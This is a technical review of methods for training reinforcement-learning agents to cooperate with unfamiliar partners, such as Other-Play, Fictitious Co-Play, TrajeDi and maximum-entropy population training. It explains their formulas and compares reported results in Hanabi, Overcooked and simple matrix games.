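In the cat/dog game, Other-Play swaps the animals in Bob's policy half the time. A code in which "on" means a cat then earns 10 points half the time and loses 10 the other half, averaging zero. Showing Bob the animal earns 7 points every time, so Other-Play favours that. In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every game. A convention such as "red means discard your first card" stops working, because the partner may see the red hint as blue.

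Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs. Two of the methods also train the agents to predict whether each of their cards is playable, discardable or neither.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
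| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points with practically no loss in self-play, so codes based on particular colours must have caused much of the gap. Card prediction raised cross-play scores even more without changing any labels. Hu and colleagues think this is because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

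Other-Play does not remove every arbitrary convention. One agent trained with it used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot disrupt this rule, because the rule treats all colours alike. Treutlein and colleagues prove more generally that several policies can be equally good under Other-Play yet incompatible with each other, and that the method provides no consistent way to choose between them.

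Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, so its high score with similar agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

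Later work shows that even ordinary self-play can avoid most of these conflicts in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, varied the entropy bonus, the standard training term that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. With a small bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. In four-player games, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

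The bonus works because a code helps little if the partner often departs from it. In the cat/dog game, if Bob is unreliable, Alice does better by showing him the animal than by sending a signal. After training, the agents drop the randomness and always take their most likely action.

This approach also has limits. If the penalty for showing the animal is 8 points instead of 3, an Alice paired with an unreliable Bob learns to end the game for 1 point, even though two reliable players would earn 2 by showing it. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. The result in Hanabi also depended on other settings. Changing how the algorithm estimates future rewards reduced the cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18.

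Other-Play and large entropy bonuses both work by getting separate training runs to learn similar strategies. This helps an agent play with an unfamiliar partner trained the same way, even if the partner's code is different. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents in Yokai scored 4.85 with partners from other versions of the program and 4.89 with partners from the same version. But anyone using these methods to produce varied training partners would get a population of near-duplicates.

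### When small differences are useful

Brittleness alone can produce a low cross-play score, so training one new agent with both partners is a more direct test of whether their strategies differ. If the new agent scores as well with each partner as that partner's own teammate does, and never has to work out which partner it has, the partners differ only in low-level behavior. A researcher who selects partners only for low cross-play scores may collect brittle agents that all have the same plan.

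Low-level variety can still improve a cooperator, because it exposes the cooperator to more states. Suppose the Button Game has ten buttons, and each of ten Alices picks one at random and always presses it. Together they would use six or seven different buttons. A Bob who trained with all ten Alices would cope with far more strangers than a Bob who trained with one, even though every Alice has the same strategy.

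Agents can also be exposed to more states without varying their partners. Gessler and colleagues changed where episodes start, and *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes changing the kitchen. However, seeing more states does not necessarily prepare an agent for a different convention, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their foraging game.

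## What do partner populations and saved checkpoints add?

Training with many partners doesn't guarantee that they follow different conventions. Researchers use "population-based training" and similar names for at least three procedures, none of which rewards agents for being different.

| Procedure | How the population changes | What happens to differences in convention |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, in the original sense | Low-scoring agents become altered copies of high-scoring ones | Copying gradually removes them |
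| Population play | Agents learn together in random pairings | A shared reward favours the most common convention |
| Training against a frozen population | Partners finish training first, then only the cooperator learns | Partners keep whatever differences they already had |

Later work on zero-shot coordination often uses "population-based training" for training against a frozen population, which has little in common with the original method.

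### Copying the best agents

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the original method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They designed it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers usually fix before training. A group of agents trains in parallel with different settings. In one version, the program periodically does the following:

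1. It ranks the agents by recent score.
2. It gives each agent in the bottom 20% the network weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
3. It multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes training.

The altered settings add some variety, but they change how an agent learns rather than which convention it follows. Copying the weights spreads one agent's behaviour to others. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of the final networks in an Atari experiment and an image-generation experiment. In each, all the final networks descended from a single starting network. Several family lines survived for much of training, but copying can only reduce their number.

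This helps with tuning because a lucky discovery by one agent soon reaches the rest, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants varied partners. Suppose a population contains pairs A and C from the earlier kitchen example, and C learns more slowly. Copies of A could replace C before it catches up, even though both conventions would eventually earn 200 points.

Carroll and colleagues combined this copying with joint training in Overcooked. They trained three agents in every pairing, then replaced the worst with an altered copy of a better one. The agents did very well together, but when paired with a model of human play, they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. They also scored significantly lower than agents trained with a human model in a study with 60 people. In the Coordination Ring layout, they usually played as if their partner would circle in one direction. When a person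 went the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

Strouse and colleagues suggest that a population of only three may have lost its diversity. Jaderberg and colleagues had also reported worse and less consistent results with populations of ten or fewer.

### Learning together under a shared reward

Population play involves no copying. Each agent Aᵢ in a population of N tries to maximise its average score with all of them:

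(1/N) × [J(Aᵢ, A₁) + J(Aᵢ, A₂) + … + J(Aᵢ, A_N)]

Strouse and colleagues used populations of 32 agents and drew both players at random for every episode, so an agent played with itself only about once in 32 episodes. An agent with a minority convention therefore scores more by switching to the majority's, as with the ten robots that met in random pairs.

A population could keep both conventions if its members learned to recognise which way a partner was about to swerve. But always swerving the same way is easier to learn, and predicting a partner's swerve becomes less useful as more agents adopt the same convention.

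Strouse and colleagues claim that population play makes cooperative agents play alike, and they cite *Pick Your Battles*, by Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in support. *Pick Your Battles* varied which members of a population trained against each other. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, populations tended to collapse to one strategy when the connections were symmetrical, as when every agent trained against every other. The agents' strategies stayed further apart when the connections ran in a circle, so that each agent trained to beat the next. Garnelo and colleagues say the collapse happens because agents with symmetrical connections all have the same objective.

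These experiments are weak evidence about cooperation, because all the games were competitive. In StarCraft II, the most complex of them, the result was reversed. Four agents that all trained against one another built 89% of the available unit types between them, while four self-play agents built 53%. On a measure of how much the two most similar agents differed in the units they built, the first group scored 39% and the second 0%.

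Agents also have different incentives in competitive and cooperative games. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent surrounded by rock players does best by playing paper, whereas in a cooperative game an agent gains by joining the majority. This incentive to conform, which the competitive games lack, is the main reason the claim about population play is plausible.

In *Investigating Partner Diversification Methods in Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2020) found that neither sampling partners nor population-based training reliably introduced diversity in cooperative tasks. Training the partners beforehand was simple and worked better.

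Population play can still produce agents that act differently. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. They measured expected action variation, roughly the probability that two agents drawn from the population choose different actions in the same situation. This variation rose with population size in every game, including Overcooked.

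Agents from larger populations also scored higher with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, but most of the improvement came from increasing the population from one agent to two. In Traffic Navigation, where eight players must reach their goals without colliding, agents from larger populations did no better than self-play agents. Larger populations also did not help in an apple-harvesting game.

These results don't rule out convergence to a single convention, because expected action variation also counts low-level differences, such as taking a different route. McKee and colleagues caution that different actions may lead to identical outcomes, and suggest measuring variation in strategy directly. A cooperator may still benefit from meeting partners who take different routes, which could explain why Strouse and colleagues found that population play worked significantly better than self-play.

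### How Fictitious Co-Play works

Strouse and colleagues avoided the pressure to conform by training every partner separately. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

In the first stage, they trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed. Each agent trained for a billion steps, and the program saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every ten million steps. The researchers then kept three checkpoints from each run:

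- the untrained agent, whose network still had its random starting values;
- a half-trained agent, whose score was closest to half the final score;
- the fully trained agent.

This produced 96 partners from 32 training runs. The extra partners required no more training, because the runs passed through these stages anyway.

In the second stage, a cooperator trained with the 96 frozen partners, one chosen at random for each episode. The cooperator had a memory, so it could base its responses on what its partner had done earlier in the episode.

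The seeds are meant to give partners different conventions, and the checkpoints are meant to give them different levels of skill. But nothing in the first stage prevents two seeds from reaching the same convention, and self-play runs often do.

Fictitious Co-Play takes its name from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against past versions of themselves. In those games, the old versions keep a learner from cycling through strategies, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back. In Fictitious Co-Play, old versions serve as less skilled teammates.

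### What the checkpoints contribute

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained some cooperators with only the 32 fully trained partners. They also varied the width of the partners' neural networks and gave only some of them a memory. They tested the cooperators with three groups of held-out partners. The scores below are the average number of soups delivered per 540-step episode across five kitchens.

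| Held-out partner | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints and varied networks | Varied networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the checkpoints sharply reduced deliveries with all three groups. Varying the networks partly made up for the missing checkpoints but added nothing when the checkpoints were present. If the smaller networks were weaker players, this variation may have helped for a reason similar to why the checkpoints did.

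The number of runs mattered much less. A cooperator trained with 12 partners, all three checkpoints from each of four runs, made 8.4 deliveries with the model of human play, far more than one trained with 32 fully trained partners from 32 runs. With all three checkpoints per run, increasing the number of runs to 32 raised deliveries to 10.6, and using 128 runs raised them only to 10.8.

These results suggest that the checkpoints help mostly by adding partners of different skill levels. The clearest evidence is the drop from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. An untrained agent acts nearly at random, so it has no convention for the cooperator to learn. In four of the five kitchens, however, one cook can make soup alone, so a cooperator trained alongside such agents can learn to do every job itself and to walk around a partner who is in the way. If it has trained only with experts, it may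 keep waiting for an untrained partner to bring a dish.

The same effect probably accounts for much of the drop with varied self-play partners. This group had 20 untrained, 20 half-trained and 20 fully trained agents. If cooperators scored the same with all 20 untrained agents as in the bottom row of the table, those trained with checkpoints would average about 12.5 with the other 40 agents, and those trained without them about 9.9. The untrained agents would then account for almost 60% of the overall difference, and the half-trained ones could account for much of the rest.

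Checkpoints also put the cooperator in unfamiliar states. A half-trained partner might leave onions on the wrong counter, block a doorway or stop halfway through a job. Gessler and colleagues varied the starting states in Overcooked and showed how much this kind of practice can help, even when the agent never trains with a new partner.

Skill differences change what a partner should do. If cook 2 from pair A is fully trained, cook 1 should carry onions and leave the serving to cook 2. If cook 2 is untrained, cook 1 should do both jobs. But this isn't a difference in convention, because the untrained cook doesn't have a convention.

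What a cooperator learns from weak partners can sometimes help it handle a convention that none of its training partners followed. Suppose it has trained only with the three checkpoints of cook 2 from pair A. It learns to carry onions when playing with the fully trained version, and the untrained version forces it to learn to serve also. When it later meets cook 2 from pair C, who carries onions, it may notice the full pot and fetch a dish.

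Training with saved checkpoints works in Overcooked only if the cooperator can tell from the state of the kitchen what needs doing. In Hanabi, the right response to a hint depends on what the partner means by it. An untrained partner gives hints more or less at random, so practising with one might teach an agent to distrust hints, but not what another agent's hints mean. The large benefit of checkpoints in Overcooked therefore may not carry over to games where players rely on arbitrary signals.

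### Playing with people

Strouse and colleagues also tested their agents with 114 people recruited online. After a short tutorial, each person played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each kitchen, with partners trained by different methods. After every second episode, they compared their last two partners on a five-point scale.

Participants received 10 cents for each soup served, and their average bonus was $6.74. That is about 67 soups per person, or a little over three per episode across all types of partner.

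Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soup on average, and people preferred these agents overall. The table gives t-statistics, which divide a difference by its standard error. Larger values are stronger evidence that a difference exists, but they do not measure its size.

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups served | People's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t = 12.3 | t = 4.9 (p < 0.001) |
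| Population play | t = 8.2 | t = 2.5 (p = 0.011) |
| Training with a human model | t = 7.8 | t = 2.0 (p = 0.047) |
| Fictitious Co-Play without checkpoints | t = 14.4 | t = 3.0 (p = 0.003) |

All four differences in soups served were significant at p < 0.001. The evidence on preferences was weaker, especially in the comparison with agents trained with a human model. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred other agents. Preferences also did not always match scores. People clearly preferred agents trained with a human model to population-play agents, although they served about as much soup with each.

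The agents' movements may explain why Fictitious Co-Play did well. People often stood still, which a fully trained self-play partner rarely does. Fictitious Co-Play agents moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other type of agent, which suggests that their partners blocked them less often. In kitchens with two pots, they split their use about 55 to 45, much as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Fictitious Co-Play agents could have learned this from partners that favoured different pots, or from working around unskilled partners.

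The study shows that the checkpoints helped the cooperator play with real people, but not that it had learned to handle different conventions. Most participants had only just learned the controls and were probably slow and made mistakes, so experience with weak partners would have helped regardless of conventions. People can also adapt to the agent. One participant described partners that seemed to choose a role and stick to it, leaving the participant to take the other. Such a team can score well even if the agent never adjusts.

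Researchers now use Fictitious Co-Play mainly as a baseline for newer methods, as in the 73-person Overcooked study by Zhang and colleagues. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes another way to vary partners' skill, by generating the partners during training without first training a population.

Strouse and colleagues warned that more complex games might require an unrealistically large number of partners to cover enough strategies. One solution they proposed was to add a training objective that rewards partners for behaving differently.

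## How does trajectory diversity push partners apart?

*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) introduced TrajeDi, an objective that scores a population by how much its members' trajectories differ. Training raises this score along with the usual game scores. A longer paper with the same title (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) tests the method in Hanabi.

### Measuring how far policies differ

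TrajeDi builds on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which here compares each policy's trajectories with the average for the population. A policy that plays with a copy of itself produces some trajectories often and others rarely. Let P(τ | πᵢ) be the probability that policy πᵢ produces trajectory τ, and let P̄(τ) be the average of that probability over all n policies. The divergence is

JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Eᵢ[log(P(τ | πᵢ) / P̄(τ))]

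where Eᵢ is the average over the trajectories that πᵢ produces and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose two policies differ only in which way they walk around a kitchen island. If one always goes clockwise and the other always goes anticlockwise, each trajectory has probability 1 under the policy that produces it and 1/2 averaged over both. Every logarithm is then log 2, so the divergence is 0.693. If each policy goes its preferred way only 90% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.368, and if both behave identically it is 0. The maximum for n policies is log n, reached when no two ever produce the same trajectory, so the policy that played could be identified from a single episode.

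The probability of a trajectory depends on how the game responds and on which actions the policy chooses. The game's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, so the game's part cancels out of the ratio. The ratio can therefore be calculated without knowing the game's rules. A training program can record an episode played by one policy, calculate how likely every other policy would have been to choose the same actions, and adjust the networks to increase the divergence.

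These adjustments require action probabilities that change smoothly as the network changes. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, point out that many agents simply take the action with the highest estimated value. A small change to such an agent's network usually doesn't affect its choice, so the program can't determine which changes would make the agent more distinctive.

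### Why compare whole trajectories?

Earlier diversity measures compared the actions that policies choose in a given state, or how often they visit each state. Lupu and colleagues consider these measures inadequate for games with several agents, where a player may need to act on everything it has observed so far. In Hanabi, for example, whether to play a card can depend on a hint from three turns ago.

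For example, suppose a player moves left or right twice, and the state does not record the first move. Policy 1 chooses its first move at random and then repeats it. Policy 2 also starts at random but then makes the opposite move. Both policies go left half the time in every state, so comparing their actions state by state shows no difference. But policy 1 produces only left-left and right-right, and policy 2 only left-right and right-left, so their trajectories never coincide and the divergence is log 2.

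*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) uses the simpler alternative, adding the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policies' action probabilities in the current state to the reward at each step. This misses little in Overcooked if the cooks act only on what they currently see, but it could miss differences in how Hanabi players use earlier hints.

### One different action in 400 steps

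Comparing whole trajectories creates a different problem, because a brief difference can count as much as a lasting one. Two deterministic policies for a 400-step Overcooked episode might choose the same action in every state except one, where one policy has the cook take a step and the other has it wait. Both soon return to the same course, but neither policy could have produced the other's exact trajectory, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.693. Two policies that divided the work differently for the whole episode would score no higher.

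Lupu and colleagues warn that nearly identical policies could reach the maximum of the trajectory diversity measure by differing in a single action. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at one moment instead of learning a different walk.

TrajeDi therefore adds a setting, γ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is separate from the γ that discounts later rewards. For each step t of a trajectory, the method calculates a local action kernel:

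δᵢₜ(τ) = Πₖ πᵢ(aₖ | sₖ)ʷ, where w = γ^|t − k|

The kernel multiplies together the probabilities that πᵢ assigns to the recorded actions, with k running over all the steps. Actions far from step t have a smaller exponent w, which brings their factors closer to 1 and makes them matter less. The TrajeDi score compares each policy's kernel with the average kernel δ̄ₜ, then averages over all T steps:

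JSDᵧ(π₁, …, πₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Eᵢ[(1/T) Σₜ log(δᵢₜ(τ) / δ̄ₜ(τ))]

At γ = 1, every exponent is 1 and the score equals the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence over trajectories. At γ = 0, the kernel for each step contains only the action at that step. The two policies above then score log 2 at the step where they differ and 0 at the other 399, for an average of (log 2)/400, or about 0.0017. Two deterministic policies that differed at every step would still score log 2, or about 0.693.

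For strictly deterministic policies, any positive γ, even 0.01, would give the full 0.693. If a policy would never choose a recorded action, its kernel contains a zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Agents usually keep some randomness during training, and γ then has a gradual effect. Suppose that halfway through the episode, one policy goes left 95% of the time and right 5% of the time, while the other does the reverse. The formula gives these scores:

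| γ | Policies differ at one step | Policies differ this way at all 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.495 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.693 |

At γ = 1, a single difference is rewarded 71% as much as 400 differences. That share falls to 6% at γ = 0.9 and 0.25% at γ = 0. Rahman and colleagues chose TrajeDi as a baseline for their own method because changing γ lets a researcher move between comparing single actions and comparing whole trajectories.

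The γ setting controls how much a brief difference counts compared with a lasting one. Sarkar and colleagues object that the measure ignores the task reward, so no value of γ makes it track whether a difference matters to a teammate. For example, a cook who shuffles from side to side when there is nothing to do would differ from a motionless cook at many steps, and would score well even at γ = 0.

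### The full objective

Partners could easily differ by playing badly in different ways. TrajeDi discourages this by combining the diversity score with three kinds of game score. It trains n partners and one further policy, BR, which is meant to be a best response to all of them. Training minimises the following loss:

L(BR, π₁, …, πₙ) = −[Σᵢ (J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)) + J(BR, BR) + α JSDᵧ(π₁, …, πₙ)]

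The terms J(πᵢ, πᵢ) reward each partner for playing well with its own copy. J(BR, πᵢ) rewards BR and each partner for playing well together, and J(BR, BR) rewards BR for playing well with itself. The weight α sets how much diversity counts toward the total. Diversity adds at most α log n, because JSDᵧ cannot exceed log n. With two partners and α = 10, greater diversity can make up for a loss of at most 6.9 points in combined game score.

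BR is the cooperator, but unlike in Fictitious Co-Play, its partners are still learning. J(BR, πᵢ) depends on both policies, so training also pushes each partner towards behaviour that BR can cooperate with.

Later studies differ in whether they train the final agent jointly with the TrajeDi population. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) uses TrajeDi to train a population of eight agents, then trains the cooperator in a separate stage. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains each population jointly with a best response, which is the final product. It trains several such populations and combines their best responses by majority vote.

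### A game with ten best outcomes

Lupu and colleagues first tested the objective in a game with a single move. Player 1 picks one of ten rows and player 2 picks one of ten columns, without conferring. Column 1 scores 1 point with either row 1 or row 2. Rows 3 to 10 each score 1 point with the column of the same number, and 0.02 with a neighbouring column between 3 and 10. Every other combination scores nothing.

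Ten combinations therefore pay the full point, and self-play can settle on any of them. Suppose that each self-play agent learns one of the ten with equal probability, and that two such agents then play together, one choosing the row and the other the column. There are three ways for them to score:

- They choose column 1 with row 1 or row 2, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 and contributes 0.04.
- They choose the same number between 3 and 10, which has probability 8 × 0.01 and contributes 0.08.
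- They choose neighbouring numbers between 3 and 10, which contributes 14 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.003.

The expected cross-play score is about 0.12. Players who picked rows and columns completely at random would average 0.10.

A diverse population leads to column 1 because it is the only column that gives the full point with two rows. The table compares three possible results of training a population of two partners, each of which knows one row and one column. The game score is the sum of the five J terms in the loss.

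| Partner 1 | Partner 2 | BR | Game score | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5, column 5 | Row 5, column 5 | Row 5, column 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Row 5, column 5 | Row 8, column 8 | Row 5, column 5 | 4 | 0.693 | 4 + 0.693α |
| Row 1, column 1 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 1, column 1 | 5 | 0.693 | 5 + 0.693α |

The partners on the bottom line differ, but BR earns a full point with each. Partners that choose 5 and 8 are just as diverse, although BR can match only one of them. For any positive α, the solution using column 1 has the highest total.

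Setting α to 0 removes the diversity term, and the first and third lines tie at 5. Three identical policies then score as well as any other group, and training them together amounts to self-play with extra copies. Nothing leads separate populations to the same combination, so their best responses are no more likely to be compatible with each other than individual self-play agents are.

Lupu and colleagues tested this by training 50 populations of two partners with TrajeDi, 50 without it, and 50 individual agents. All three groups scored the maximum of 1 in self-play. In cross-play, the best responses trained with TrajeDi still scored 1, while the other two groups scored only slightly above chance and did not differ significantly from each other.

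The 0.02 payoffs help explain the poor scores. Against a partner choosing columns at random, rows 4 to 9 average 0.104, while rows 1 and 2 average 0.100. Lupu and colleagues say the 0.02 payoffs tend to draw policies away from the general solution. The player who chooses the column has the opposite incentive, since column 1 averages 0.20 against random rows, but this evidently wasn't enough to bring most runs to that solution.

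The two successful partners differ only at a low level. One plays row 1 and the other plays row 2, but both need a teammate who plays column 1. The partners that choose 5 and 8 differ strategically, and the loss penalises this difference because BR cannot observe which partner it has before it moves. TrajeDi succeeds in this game by finding one convention that allows harmless variation, rather than by producing a population with several conventions.

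In a longer game, BR could watch its partner and adapt, so strategically different partners need not lower the score, but they still make BR's task harder. In the kitchen example, a population of pairs A and B, which only take different routes, can reach the same maximum diversity at γ = 1 as a population of pairs A and C, which divide the jobs differently. But when BR plays with cook 2 from A or C, it must first work out which job to do, and any soups it loses in the meantime count against that population.

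A TrajeDi agent has only a modest advantage with unfamiliar partners that were trained differently. If it is paired with self-play agents spread evenly over the ten combinations, it scores 0.20 on average, which means it fails four times out of five. Those self-play agents average 0.12 with one another. No other choice would do better than 0.20 with these partners.

The result also does not hold in larger versions of the game. Hui and colleagues joined several ten-by-ten blocks into bigger tables. With 50 rows and columns and a population of two, TrajeDi and the other methods scored well in self-play but much worse in cross-play. Larger populations did not solve this problem for TrajeDi.

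The way Hui and colleagues built these tables may be partly responsible. Each block has its own column that earns the full point with two rows, so no single column is more flexible than all the others. Separate TrajeDi runs could therefore each settle on a different flexible column. This is probably not the whole explanation, because cross-play improved markedly with larger populations under Hui and colleagues' own method, ScaPT, which simulates many partners within one network.

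### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Lupu, Cui and colleagues combined TrajeDi with Other-Play, which shuffles colour names to prevent arbitrary colour codes. Their conference poster, Lupu, Cui and colleagues, *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compares three sets of agents:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agent | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 | 0.59 |
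| Best response to a pool of Other-Play agents | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Best response to such a pool with TrajeDi | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 | 0.13 |

Training with a pool alone made almost no difference, but adding TrajeDi raised cross-play scores by 0.43 points, several times the margins of error. This closed about three-quarters of the remaining gap without lowering self-play scores. The gain is still small on a 25-point scale because the individual Other-Play agents were already highly compatible.

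The gain shows that agents from separate runs of the whole procedure became more compatible. This could have happened in at least three ways. The partners may have followed different conventions that BR learned to handle. They may have departed only slightly from a shared convention, which would give BR practice in unfamiliar states. Or, as in the matrix game, diversity may have led every run to the same flexible convention. The BRs' cross-play scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

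Cui and colleagues observe that studies using diversity objectives or saved checkpoints often do not report how diverse the resulting partners are. One difficulty is that reinforcement learning has no standard measure for comparing the trajectory diversity of different agents, according to an undated abstract from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Competent Hanabi agents can differ far more than these cross-play scores suggest. Cui and colleagues paired Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that favours number hints, with Color Bot, whose training rewards favoured colour hints. Each scored over 24 with a copy of itself, but together they scored less than 5. If TrajeDi's BRs had been evenly split between two such styles and unable to adapt, their cross-play average would have been about 14. Their actual average was 24.09, so nearly all of them were compatible, but we can't tell from this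 average whether their training pools contained both styles.

Playing well with partners trained by the same method is also weak evidence that an agent will play well with others. Rank Bot scored only 9.25 with an agent that had learned from records of human games. Hui and colleagues tested this more broadly by pairing agents with 40 others trained by four self-play methods not designed for zero-shot coordination. They retrained the methods, and their version of TrajeDi used five partners that shared most of their network parameters.

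| Method | Cross-play within the method | With 40 outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.96 ± 0.49 | 7.68 ± 0.39 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 ± 0.67 | 13.48 ± 0.19 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 ± 2.47 | 14.13 ± 3.20 |

When paired with the outside agents, TrajeDi did much better than ordinary self-play, but its lead over Other-Play was well within the margin of error. Both methods scored over 8 points lower in cross-play than in the original experiment, so most of the drop probably comes from something about the training setup rather than a weakness specific to TrajeDi.

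Population size mattered more in five-player games. Within the memory limits that Hui and colleagues set, the standard version of TrajeDi could train only one partner, so its diversity term was zero by definition. With the shared network, the average score with outside agents rose from 3.71 for two partners to 8.38 for five and 9.86 for eight, then fell to 9.01 for fifteen. These scores measure how well the final agent played. A larger pool could have raised them by adding new conventions or more versions of the same one.

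## What do bonuses for varied actions and recognisable behaviour reward?

TrajeDi compares how likely each partner is to produce a whole trajectory. Two other kinds of bonus are simpler to compute. An entropy bonus rewards a population for spreading its choices over many actions. A discriminator bonus rewards a partner when a classifier can distinguish it from the rest of the population by its behaviour. Partners can receive either bonus without adopting different conventions.

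### An entropy bonus for the population

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 if the choice is certain, log 2 (0.693) for a coin toss, and log 6 (1.79) if all six actions of an Overcooked cook are equally likely. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, used it to diversify a population of self-play partners. Their method, MEP, averages the partners' action probabilities in each state s:

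π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

In each training episode, one partner plays with a copy of itself. The program adds −α log π̄(a | s) to the game's reward at every step, so an action that the population rarely chooses in that state earns more. Averaged over the population's choices, this bonus is α times the entropy of π̄, which has two parts:

H(π̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

MEP rewards only the total of two parts, the randomness of each partner's own choices and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between partners, which measures how much they disagree. The table shows this for two partners who choose between left and right, with α set to 1.

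| Partner 1 goes left | Partner 2 goes left | Randomness within partners | Disagreement | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Two partners that each choose left or right by tossing a coin get the same bonus for varied actions as a pair in which one always goes left and the other always goes right. But the coin-tossers are identical, so a cooperator that trains with them never has to work out which partner it has.

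The game's own reward can favour a population whose members disagree. Suppose two robots meet and each must choose which way to swerve. Two copies of a robot that chooses by coin toss crash half the time. Robots that always swerve left or always swerve right never crash with their own copies, so a population with one of each has the highest total.

Gradual learning may still not find it. Suppose that both robots start by swerving left and earn 1 point for avoiding a crash. To switch sides gradually, one of them must at some point swerve each way half the time. The average game score then drops from 1 to 0.75, while the entropy of π̄ is 0.562, so the bonus makes up for the loss only if α exceeds 0.44. Zhao and colleagues used an α of 0.01 in four Overcooked kitchens and 0.04 in Forced Coordination. At 0.01, the bonus adds at most 7 points on average over a 400-step episode, about a third of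 what one soup earns.

Many choices in Overcooked barely affect the score, such as which way to walk around an island or whether to shuffle while waiting. For these choices, nothing favours partners that act differently from one another over partners that each act randomly. In Hanabi, randomness may even make partners more alike, since Forkel and colleagues found that rewarding randomness led separate training runs to compatible strategies.

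Zhao and colleagues also tried a bonus that adds the partners' average entropy to a measure of how much each pair of partners differs. The pairwise measure has no upper limit, and computing it takes time proportional to the square of the population size. They prove that the entropy of π̄ is never larger than the sum of the two terms. Cooperators trained with the entropy of π̄ as the bonus scored higher than those trained with the sum.

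### What the bonus changed in Overcooked

At the weights that Zhao and colleagues chose, the bonus had little effect on the population's entropy in most kitchens:

| Kitchen | Entropy without bonus | Entropy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.460 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 |

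Entropy rose sharply only in Forced Coordination, where the weight was four times as large, and it fell slightly in Coordination Ring. In other layouts, larger weights raised entropy further. In Counter Circuit, a weight of 0.04 gave an entropy of 1.791, almost the maximum, meaning all six actions were about equally common across the population. Five deterministic partners could reach at most log 5, or 1.609, so at least some of the entropy came from partners acting randomly.

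Much of the partners' behaviour in the researchers' video also looks random. Without the bonus, all five pairs followed much the same routine, in which one cook passed onions and then a plate, and the other filled the pot and served. With the bonus, their movements were less synchronised. One cook threw an onion into a random spot or passed two plates in a row, and another behaved in a "highly unexpected way". The video's description does not mention any pair dividing the work differently.

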